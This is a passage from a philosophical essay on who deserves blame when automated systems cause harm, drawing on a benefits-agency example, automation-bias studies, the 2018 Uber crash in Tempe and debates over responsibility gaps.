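The officer's self-control is also doubtful. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot keep her mind from wandering. The officer's queue contains about 16 errors a month, which is fewer than one per working day on average. Even if she is conscientious, she will find it hard to stay alert for them.

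The officer may want to get every case right, but her quota rewards finishing them. If she also has to write a report whenever she rejects a draft, she has a further reason to approve doubtful ones. Sterz and colleagues expect a duty to explain oneself to make some overseers more careful and to discourage others from overriding the system. A manager could reduce that discouragement by also asking overseers to explain a sample of their approvals.

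The officer thus meets the condition that an auditor can check most easily, because anyone can see that the button works. She meets the other three only partly or hardly at all.

### Measuring the difference someone could have made

Sterz and colleagues regard effectiveness as a matter of degree but offer no way to calculate it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1 for a particular outcome. The degree depends on how much less likely the outcome would have been if the agent had acted differently, and on how burdensome the alternative would have been.

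The agent's blameworthiness relative to an alternative act is δ × (N − c) / N. Here δ is how much the alternative would have reduced the probability of the outcome, or zero if it would not have reduced it. The extra cost of the alternative is c, or zero if it would have cost no more, and N is a number larger than the cost of any available act. If there are several alternatives, the degree of blameworthiness is the highest of these values.

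The discount for cost lowers an agent's blameworthiness when preventing the harm would have required a great sacrifice. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Tom's death was certain if Bob did nothing and avoidable if Bob sacrificed himself, so δ is 1, yet few people would blame Bob. With the discount, his blameworthiness is close to zero if N is only slightly larger than the cost of his life.

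In the benefits case, suppose a refusal based on a handwritten medical assessment has a 5% chance of being wrong and passing review. The officer could reduce this to 4% by reading a little longer, which would put her behind her quota. The manager could reduce it to 1% by giving officers more time for such files, which would cost more. The figures below set N at 100.

| | Risk as things were | Risk with the alternative | Extra cost | Degree of blameworthiness |
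|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 0.05 | 0.04 | 10 | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
| Manager | 0.05 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.04 × 0.7 = 0.028 |

The manager is about three times as blameworthy as the officer for the same wrong refusal, although he never saw the file. He could have reduced the risk four times as much, and the greater burden of doing so excuses him only a little. The formula is one way to compare people whose practical control differs, and the stronger version of the tracking claim requires such a comparison.

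However, the ranking depends on N, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective. A smaller N gives cost more weight. If N is 35, the officer's degree of blameworthiness is about 0.007 and the manager's about 0.006, so she becomes slightly more blameworthy. Someone also has to decide which costs count. A manager might value his annual bonus at 30 and an officer might value her job at 30, but only losing the job seems a decent excuse.

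Someone must also choose which probabilities to use in the formula. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not always use the agent's own. They imagine a doctor who honestly believes that a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read a warning about patients with heart disease. If such a patient dies, they would use the probability the doctor should have assigned. Applying the formula therefore requires first judging what the agent should have foreseen and whether any ignorance was culpable.

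The result also depends on how the outcome is described. Suppose 100 such files arrive in a month and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one claimant is wrongly refused is 99.4%. The officer's extra care on every file would reduce it only to 98.3%, while the manager's change would reduce it to 63%. His reduction is over 30 times as large as hers, compared with four times for a single file. An assessment of how the officer treated one claimant should use that claimant's refusal as the outcome. The monthly figure is more useful for judging the manager, because he decides for all the claimants at once.

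An act can be right overall even if the agent has a high degree of blameworthiness for one of its outcomes. If someone diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count him as fully blameworthy for the one death, although he was right to save the five. They treat intention separately for this reason. The formula also has no threshold for reasonable care, so the officer would get a positive score even if she had taken all reasonable care.

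Blame is also hard to assign within groups. If each of many fishermen justifiably expects the others to overfish, his own restraint would hardly affect the collapse of the stock, so each has a very low degree of blameworthiness. But together they could easily have prevented the collapse, so the group's degree of blameworthiness is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members. A developer, an agency and its officers could likewise each have a low degree of blameworthiness while the group's is high, which is one way a responsibility gap might arise.

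### Automation bias

Even a competent person with enough time may lack practical control over a system's recommendations because of automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known medical experiment on this, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

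| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All of these radiologists were trained to read mammograms and free to reject the suggestion. The very experienced ones still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the figures do not measure how often this happens in hospitals, because the product did not exist and its supposed suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which is a high error rate.

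A newer experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers assess 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 with them. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. The contrast with the mammogram study may be due to chance, since there were so few readers, or false marks on a scan may be easier to dismiss than a wrong overall rating. Both experiments suggest that experience gives people some protection, but it would be unwise to rely on it completely.

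Automation bias makes it harder to say whether someone could have done better. Suppose a radiologist accepts a system's wrong suggestion about a scan she would have read correctly on her own. She clearly has the competence, and her error looks careless in hindsight. But if most radiologists make the same error after seeing the same suggestion, it is hard to call her less careful than a reasonable member of her profession. Trusting a system that is nearly always right is also a sensible way to use limited attention.

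The people who design the work can do more about the bias than the person reading the system's output can. Sterz and colleagues suggest training overseers on cases the system gets wrong, and showing them its output only after they have reached their own view. They acknowledge that research on overseers has had mixed results, with people catching the errors of some systems and missing those of others. The benefits officer sees the drafted refusal before anything else and has no time to form her own view first.

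### Feeling responsible with fewer options

A designer might prevent bad choices by removing the unsafe options. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility in *Don't blame me*. Their 274 participants each watched ten short videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In every video, the drone ran into difficulty and handed control to the participant, who had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI left all six actions selectable for some participants, and for others greyed out unsafe ones so that four, two or one remained.

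Participants with one selectable action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and these three groups did not differ significantly from each other. Those with one action also felt that they knew less and had less causal influence. They chose faster and more accurately, as one would expect when the single remaining action was the right one. Participants rarely rejected every action, and even those with only one did so in only about 3% of their decisions.

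According to the paper's abstract, participants' judgments of the AI and its developer did not change. In the detailed results, however, participants with one action judged the AI significantly differently from those with six, while judgments of the developer did not differ significantly.

Participants given only one action were still formally free to reject it, but they seem to have understood that this freedom was worth little, because rejecting it would not have rescued the drone. Faas and colleagues read this as support for the view that pseudo-options do not make people responsible.

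Two options were enough to restore the feeling of responsibility. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so participants with six actions had no more power to prevent it than those with one. Those with six still felt more responsible when asked afterwards, though some may have been thinking of earlier crashes they could have avoided. The feeling may follow apparent choice more closely than actual control.

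If this result carries over to the benefits officer with her two buttons, she will feel responsible for refusals she had no time to check, and her agency could cite that feeling as proof that its oversight is real. Faas and colleagues warn designers against leaving people such token choices. Their participants were not professional overseers, and no real drone was at risk. Participants also reported only how responsible they felt, and a survey cannot settle whether they were responsible.

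### The moral crumple zone

An organisation can benefit from giving someone formal power without practical control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, because the nearest human operator takes the blame.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining out of the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level. The operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps, which made the accident much worse. The press initially blamed human error. The designers who had left out the indicator and the managers who had put up with faulty equipment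 for weeks received less attention.

Elish thinks a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat because the structure of the system produces it. In aviation, American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although an autopilot flies most of the time. Regulators certify the autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

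Not every accident with an automated machine produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. Investigators had spent months on the accidents and found the manufacturer at fault before the public heard of them. Elish expects operators to take the blame mainly when an accident attracts publicity before anyone has had time to investigate.

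### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

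| Seconds before impact | What the car's system did | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle | Was looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Was looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | Was looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her | Was looking down |
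| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second | Looked up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the driver took over | Took the steering wheel |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had introduced the one-second pause to stop the car from braking violently at false alarms. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking system. Uber relied on the driver to deal with emergencies, but Uber's system gave her no alert when the pause began.

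The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to be useful, since the fastest average takeover time in the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected was 0.7 seconds. Vasquez's practical control therefore depended on watching the road herself.

If she had been watching, she would probably have had enough time. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second. At the rate of braking the police thought possible on that road, it could have stopped in roughly 22 metres, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at that speed. To stop in time, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have had to notice Herzberg about 2.6 seconds before impact. Herzberg appears on the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than in the recording. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would likely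 have been able to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had recently removed the second employee from its test cars, which gave the remaining one more to do. The company recorded drivers on camera but rarely checked the recordings, and it did little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that typically comes with watching a machine that works. Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak supervision of testing also contributed.

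Prosecutors treated the driver and the company differently. Polk (2019), the attorney of a neighbouring county, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber. In a one-page letter, she found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part and gave no reasons. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme.

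Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in* (2023). The authorities said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone while the show played on the passenger seat. They asked the judge to consider Uber's part in the crash, especially its decision to put her in the car alone.

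Vasquez does not fit Elish's definition very well, since her control was not especially limited. She could brake or steer at any moment, and the NTSB found that neither fatigue nor a lack of experience or knowledge of the system played a part. Monotony might explain inattention, but it is a weaker excuse for placing a phone below the dashboard and repeatedly looking at it. If she was reading work messages, she has a somewhat better excuse and Uber is more at fault.

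The case fits Elish's account better if one asks who escaped blame. Within days, before investigators had examined the software, the local police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault. Yet Uber had months in which it could have kept the second employee, left Volvo's braking system on or watched its own recordings. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, both the driver and the company could be highly blameworthy, because degrees of blameworthiness do not have to add up to 1. The driver's fault gave prosecutors a good reason to charge her but no reason to clear the company, and Polk's letter does not make clear why the company was cleared.

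### How observers divide the blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues tested whether ordinary people judge such cases in the same way. In five studies, they described crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. One was the main driver, and the other was supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes. Participants rated each on a 100-point scale, and in most of the studies they rated both blame and causal responsibility.

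If only one of the two made a mistake, participants blamed that one far more, whether it was the person or the machine. If both did, as in Tempe, they blamed the machine less than the person. In the first study, the machine's average rating was 57 when it was the main driver and a person monitored it, but 68 for the same behaviour when a second machine monitored it. Having a person at the wheel apparently reduced the machine's share of the blame.

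The size of the effect varied a good deal. When both were at fault, the person's rating was about 17 points higher than the machine's in each of the first two studies. The gap was about 11 points in the fourth study, in which participants read realistic newspaper articles, but only 2.6 points when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read similar articles. Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too lenient with manufacturers and that national safety standards might have to make up for it. A gap of 2.6 points is weak support for that argument, although vivid details in a real trial, such as footage of a driver looking at her phone, could widen it.

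Together with those of Faas and colleagues, these results suggest that an operator with little control may feel less responsible for an accident than observers think she is. People left with a single option felt less responsible, while observers who read about a person and a machine failing together blamed the person more. However, the experiments used different tasks, and nobody seems to have asked both operators and observers to judge the same accident.

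### Accepting the role

A natural objection to Elish is that operators who accept a role accept some of its risk. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Uber paid her to do it, and other road users depended on her. If monitors could excuse their lapses by saying that monitoring is boring, nobody could safely entrust the task to anyone.

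This is a good argument for holding operators to duties they can perform. By taking the job, Vasquez acquired a prospective responsibility that a passenger in the same seat would not have had. She also had to explain what she was doing when the car hit Herzberg. But the prosecutor did not need to argue that Vasquez had accepted a risk. She could have watched the road, so she was to blame for not doing it even if responsibility requires practical control.

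The objection that the operator accepted the role is needed only where the operator could not have prevented the harm, and it is much weaker in those cases. Accepting a role does not give anyone more time or better information. It may justify an agreement about who pays if something goes wrong, as when a contractor takes on a risk for a higher price, but agreeing to take the blame is not enough to make someone deserve it.

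How much someone has accepted also depends on what she knew and whether she could refuse. An airline captain has years of training and the authority to refuse to fly an aircraft she considers unsafe, so she has some real control before she takes off. The benefits officer may have learned about the quota only after she started, and she cannot refuse the files in her queue. She accepted a duty to read each file as well as she can in a minute and to report that a minute is too short. Once she has done both, the fact that she took the job is no reason to blame her for the errors that remain.

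## Harm for which nobody had enough foresight or control

In every version of the benefits case so far, somebody could have done better, usually the manager who set the quota. Suppose instead that everyone acted reasonably. The developer tested the system thoroughly and told the agency that two in every thousand drafted refusals were wrong. Trained officers spend ten minutes on each file and catch half of these errors. Of 100,000 refusals a year, about 100 are still wrong, compared with 300 when officers did all the work themselves.

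One of the 100 goes to a woman whose doctor wrote "MS", meaning multiple sclerosis, in a letter that also mentioned a successful heart operation. The system interpreted "MS" as mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and inferred that she had recovered. The officer read the letter the same way, as a reasonable officer would have. The woman lost her home before she won her appeal. If responsibility requires foresight and control, nobody seems to be responsible for this harm.

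### The responsibility gap argument

The computer scientist and philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), where he argues that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot deal with machines that learn. An operator can find out from the manual how an ordinary machine will behave, and this gives her control over it. She is responsible if she burns her house down with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because the usual understanding of candles gave her no reason to expect that.

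A learning machine changes after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The lift had adjusted itself to the building's traffic, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what it would do that day. Such systems learn by trial and error, so some errors are part of how they work. Human supervision often fails because the machine has better information than the supervisor or acts too fast.

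*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) considers an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and it has since learned from experiences they did not choose. The commanding officer did not select the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Yet Sparrow thinks someone must be responsible for every death in war, because respect for the enemy requires it and grieving relatives are entitled to know who decided and why.

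Together, Matthias and Sparrow give the following argument:

1. Someone is responsible for a harm only if she had enough foresight of it and enough control over it.
2. Nobody has enough foresight of, or control over, some of the harms that learning systems cause.
3. So nobody is responsible for those harms.
4. But someone ought to be.

Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must therefore find a new way to deal with responsibility. Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use autonomous weapons, because either nobody answers for the deaths or an officer is punished for something he did not control.

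The argument is an objection to the tracking claim because that claim supplies premise 1. The stricter the claim's conditions, the more harms nobody answers for. Almost every wrongful refusal is such a harm if an officer must have foreseen the particular mistake, but few are if it is enough that she could foresee some mistakes. A critic could say that the conditions must be too strict if nobody answers for 100 ruined claimants a year.

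### Responsibility for taking the risk

Many philosophers deny premise 2 on the grounds that somebody chose to use the system. Under the definition in Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't. Suppose she sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. She controls whether it might bomb anyone at all, but not whether it bombs one particular column of soldiers, because in a similar situation it might have bombed another column or none.

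Himmelreich compares her with a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which of them dies, but it would be absurd to deny that he is responsible. Peter Königs similarly challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when a gap arises, since someone who knowingly releases a dangerous machine is still responsible even if the machine is unpredictable.

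This reply depends on how the harm is described, as disputes about foreseeability often do. Matthias argues in a footnote that statistical knowledge cannot settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors. He is right that such knowledge does not identify the executive who will be stranded. But people who run hospitals or railways are responsible for risks they know only as rates, and the director of the benefits agency knows her system's error rate.

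The outcome that Himmelreich says the commander controls is very broad, which weakens his reply. The outcome, "some targets are bombed or no targets are bombed", is true whatever the weapon does after she launches it, so she controls only whether to launch. She is therefore responsible for taking a risk, and whether she is to blame depends on whether the risk was justified. Himmelreich accepts this in the case of a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber. The climber and a ranger die. The commander has to answer for her decision, but she may not be blameworthy if it was sensible.

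Himmelreich also limits his claim to people who have an option without the risk. The agency's director has no such option, since officers working alone would wrongly refuse even more people. She can reduce wrongful refusals from about 300 a year to about 100, but she can't eliminate them. She can still give a good explanation for choosing the system. The claimant gets an account of the policy that led to her refusal, although nobody is to blame for the refusal. This is compatible with the tracking claim if that claim is read as a limit on blame.

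Sparrow accepts a reply of this kind for weapons that are merely unpredictable. An officer who fires artillery accepts that shells may miss, and he is responsible if they do. Sparrow thinks that truly autonomous machines are different because they make their own choices, and he compares their programmers to the parents of grown-up children. But grown-up children are responsible for their own actions, unlike the machine in his example. His comparison with child soldiers is closer, because children make choices that their commanders do not control and yet are not fully responsible for them. Most people would still blame a commander who sent children into battle, but part of that blame is for exploiting the children, so the comparison does not settle whether anyone is responsible for what an autonomous machine does. That question hardly affects the benefits system, which has no aims of its own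 and is much more like artillery than like a child.

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap for a different reason. He thinks holding others responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace this kind of disagreement to Peter Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*. On one view, whether people are responsible depends on facts such as how much control they had, and resentment is at best a guide to those facts. On the view they attribute to Strawson, practices of resentment and praise determine who is responsible. Someone who holds this view can expect the practices to change until no gap remains.

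The tracking claim belongs with the first view. Oimann and Tollon discuss a difficulty for the second view, which is that young children would not become responsible even if most people started to hold them responsible. Its defenders answer that a response must also be fitting. But then they need to explain why it would be fitting to resent an officer who read an ambiguous letter as anyone else would have, and it is hard to see how they could explain this without mentioning what she knew and could do.

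### Many hands, and why blame is not a fixed sum

In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that learning systems do not create a new moral problem. On this view, either the supposed responsibility gap is a case of the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who is responsible for what, or we have to accept that groups can be responsible.

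*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates the problem of many hands with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another person had not checked them, and the designers had not given the captain a warning light. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was working out how responsible each one was. In a true responsibility gap, there would be no responsible person for an investigation to find.

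Shares of blame for a disaster need not add up to a fixed total, so having more contributors does not necessarily mean less blame for each. Compensation does have a fixed total. If a court orders three companies to compensate a claimant for a loss of £8,000, their shares must add up to £8,000. But suppose two nurses, acting together, each inject a patient with a dose that would be lethal alone. Each is fully to blame for the death, and neither would be more to blame if she had acted by herself. Likewise, the designers' failure to include a light did not make the crew member on the *Herald* any less at fault for sleeping.

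The total blame can also be very small even when the harm is great, as with the fishermen who together destroy a fish stock. Suppose ten teams at the agency, unaware of each other, each make a sensible saving that adds ten wrongful refusals a year. Together they cause 100 wrongful refusals a year, but none of the teams deserves much blame.

Philip Pettit, quoted by Himmelreich, describes a responsibility gap as a "deficit in the accounting books". If blame is not a fixed sum, however, there is no account to balance, and showing that blame is missing requires some other way to tell how much there should be. Sparrow and Himmelreich both imagine that a human had done what the machine did. Himmelreich includes this comparison in his definition, so that a gap exists only if a human who had done the same would have been responsible.

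By that test, there is no gap in the benefits case, because a person did make the same mistake and was not to blame for it. A gap is more likely if a system makes an error that no competent person would make and that reviewers cannot see. Even then, the test is doubtful. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call it the "anthropomorphic mistake" and suggest comparing such machines with young children, who are not moral agents either. Nobody thinks blame is missing when a toddler breaks something.

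### When the organisation is to blame

Even if every person acted reasonably, the agency as a whole may have acted badly. List and Pettit, whose work Veluwenkamp and Hindriks summarise, argue that an organisation's procedures can lead it to do things that none of its members supports. Suppose the agency's three board members vote separately on whether the system meets each of three conditions, and the agency will use it if each condition gets a majority. If each member thinks the system fails a different condition, every condition passes by two votes to one, and the agency uses a system that no member thinks meets all three.

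| Board member | Is it accurate enough? | Do officers catch enough errors? | Are appeals fast enough? | Would this member use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Brown | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Clark | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The agency introduces the system although every member thinks it unsafe. Each member voted honestly and had good evidence, but the agency as a whole could have combined their doubts, and it had complete control over whether to proceed. If an organisation can have foresight, competence and control of its own, then under the tracking claim it can be responsible even when all its members are excused.

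The philosopher David Copp argues that organisations are moral agents, using cases where every member has an excuse or a justification. He reasons that somebody must be to blame, and if no member is, the organisation must be. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that he assumes what he should prove. An organisation that could not respond to moral reasons would be exempt from blame, as a child is, however strongly people felt that somebody should be guilty. A better argument is that organisations do respond to moral reasons, since they can study their mistakes, change their rules and apologise.

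Cases like the board's may also be rarer than they seem. If Ahmed, Brown and Clark had talked for five minutes, they would have found that they all opposed the system. Members who let a voting rule override their unanimous opinion probably bear some blame.

Group responsibility is most useful where information or small risks are scattered across an organisation, as with the ten teams, whose savings somebody ought to have added up. It does not help the claimant whose doctor wrote "MS". The agency as a whole is not to blame for that harm, because it knew its error rate, compared it with the alternative and chose the safer method.

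### Gaps in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but it is impossible to blame any human for it. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But nobody can have a reason to do what is impossible, so if it is impossible to blame anyone, blame is not fitting.

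They also explain why people believe in gaps. Some people assume that someone deserves blame because something terrible happened, when it may have been an accident. Others look only at those directly involved and overlook designers, managers or regulators whose earlier failures made the harm likely. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that such a harm is either blameless or indirectly somebody's fault.

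This explanation is persuasive, but the incoherence argument does not address part of what Sparrow meant. "Someone ought to be responsible" can mean that blame is fitting now, even though there is nobody to blame. It can also mean that an army should not have used a weapon unless someone would be responsible for what it did. That demand is coherent, because the army could have met it by not using the weapon. In the benefits case, the same demand would mean that the agency must not use the system unless someone can answer for its refusals. The director can answer for them, as long as that does not require accepting blame.

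For Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, the real problem is a control gap, which exists when an agent has less control than it ought to have. A machine that is not a moral agent ought to behave as if it responded to moral reasons, at least well enough to keep the risk to others acceptable. A control gap can exist before anyone is hurt. They compare a drunk driver, whose impaired control exposes others to too much risk even if he gets home safely, with a sober driver who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes.

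The people who build, buy and regulate a system have a duty to close its control gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to do so:

- making the agent a moral agent, which is more realistic for an organisation than for a machine;
- giving its operators meaningful human control;
- adding technical safeguards;
- restricting where and how it may operate.

People who neglect this duty are indirectly to blame if an accident follows. Operators who could not overcome the defect have an excuse, as the officer did when her manager gave her a minute for each file.

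This account's implications are less clear when everyone has acted reasonably. If 100 wrongful refusals a year is an acceptable risk, there is no control gap and the misread letter was an accident. If 100 is too many, there is a control gap, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say it must be due to a failure by the people who set up the system. That does not seem to follow, because a system can be more dangerous than anyone could reasonably have discovered, for example if doctors began to use an abbreviation differently after the tests. Nobody would then be to blame for the control gap. Somebody would still have a duty to close it once they knew, and if the agency did nothing after the woman's appeal, someone would be to blame if the next claimant with "MS" in her file was wrongly refused.

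In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes replacing the old concept of a responsibility gap with two concepts. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame. A control misalignment is a problem with who has control. This is an improvement, because the two problems need different remedies. Better records would help identify who was to blame in the *Herald* case, but they would not give an officer more time to read.

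The control-gap account fits the tracking claim well because it keeps foresight and control as conditions for blame and treats a lack of control as a reason to act. However, it depends heavily on a standard of acceptable risk. The agency has an interest in setting a lax standard, and the people who lose their homes usually have no say in it.

### Another rule for allocating responsibility

Some philosophers accept that nobody meets the ordinary conditions and propose a different rule. Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, would assign responsibility primarily to people who intentionally and voluntarily exercised "prerequisite control" and expected to benefit personally from doing so. Prerequisite control is control over an earlier step that caused the situation to be uncontrolled. According to Gong, every responsibility gap in theory involves at least one such person.

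In the benefits case, the developer clearly qualifies, because its owners chose to build a system whose individual decisions nobody could predict, and they expected a profit. The officer does not qualify, because she had no part in that choice. The director is harder to place, because she introduced the system but the savings went to taxpayers. She may have hoped for a promotion, but if that hope counts as expecting a personal benefit, almost everyone who makes a decision at work expects a personal benefit. If it does not count, some gaps probably contain nobody who qualifies. For example, a charity might use a free tool released by a volunteer who gains nothing from it.

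Prerequisite control resembles tracing, which bases blame on an earlier choice, so this condition of Gong's rule preserves part of the tracking claim. But tracing also requires the harm to have been foreseeable, and neither of Gong's conditions includes foresight. The benefit condition rests on a different idea of fairness, that those who gain from a risky activity should also bear its losses, regardless of their foresight, competence or control.

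This idea supports making the developer pay, but it does not show that the developer deserves blame for a thoroughly tested system whose error rate it disclosed. Expected profit can make someone more blameworthy if it tempted her to impose a risk she could not otherwise justify, but nobody in this version of the case imposed such a risk. Gong's proposal is compatible with the tracking claim as a rule about who should compensate the claimant, but not as a rule about blame.

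Other proposals assign responsibility by rank or by agreement. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke (2013) distributes it along the military chain of command, among a weapon's creators and its civilian and military superiors. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever a machine does. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* is about whether people could take responsibility simply by declaring that they do.

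Schulzke's proposal fits the tracking claim if it holds superiors responsible for what they knew and decided, but not if it holds them responsible because of their rank alone. The director could promise in advance to investigate every wrongful refusal, explain it, and resign if there were too many. Such a promise would give claimants someone to turn to, and she would be at fault if she broke it. But she cannot make herself deserve blame for the misread letter by announcing that she does, any more than she could make herself deserve praise that way.

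### Gaps that may be tolerable or welcome

The remaining reply denies premise 4, that someone ought to be responsible. Matthias himself describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio from Earth. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. If this is acceptable for an ordinary machine, he needs to explain why it would be intolerable for a learning one. The most likely reason is that people choose to rely on learning machines on a large scale, so harm that is nobody's fault becomes a regular result of policy instead of an occasional misfortune.

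John Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face tragic choices, in which every option wrongs somebody or sacrifices something important, and whoever chooses has to live with it. A hospital with one ventilator and two patients might spare its doctors this burden by letting a machine decide. The benefit is lost if people then insist on holding a doctor responsible for the machine's choice. Lauritz Munch, Jakob Mainz and Jens Christian Bjerring go further, arguing that being responsible for a wrong is bad for a person in itself, so there is some reason to welcome a gap even when the choice is not tragic.

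Danaher's argument does not apply to the benefits refusal. The claimant met the legal conditions, so she was entitled to her money, and nobody had to sacrifice her for another claimant. Munch and his co-authors' argument does apply, because automation spares officers from making some wrong decisions. But this benefit is small compared with the claimant's home, and it would be a poor reason to automate if the system made more mistakes than the officers did. The better defence of tolerating the gap is that 200 fewer people a year are wrongly refused. Those people would suffer if the agency had to go back to the old method so that someone could be blamed for each mistake.

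Sceptics about blame, such as Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso, reject premise 4 more radically. They believe nobody ever deserves blame in the sense that would justify making them suffer, because people's characters and choices ultimately result from factors beyond their control. On this view, the misread letter differs from an ordinary crime only in degree, and society should focus on preventing and repairing harm. Someone can accept the tracking claim's limit on blame without going this far, but the sceptics show that people can get much of what they want from responsibility without anyone being guilty.

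Even though everyone acted reasonably, the agency can pay the woman her arrears, help her find a new home, tell her how the mistake happened and make the system flag ambiguous abbreviations. She may still want a culprit. Danaher has called the lack of one a "retribution gap", and people who feel it strongly may blame whoever was nearest, in this case the officer whose name is on the letter. Sparrow thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for a death as well as why it happened, and his point also applies to her. An explanation that finds nobody at fault may not satisfy that demand, and some philosophers think that people owe more than an explanation for harm they cause without fault.

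## Bad luck and answering for harm without fault

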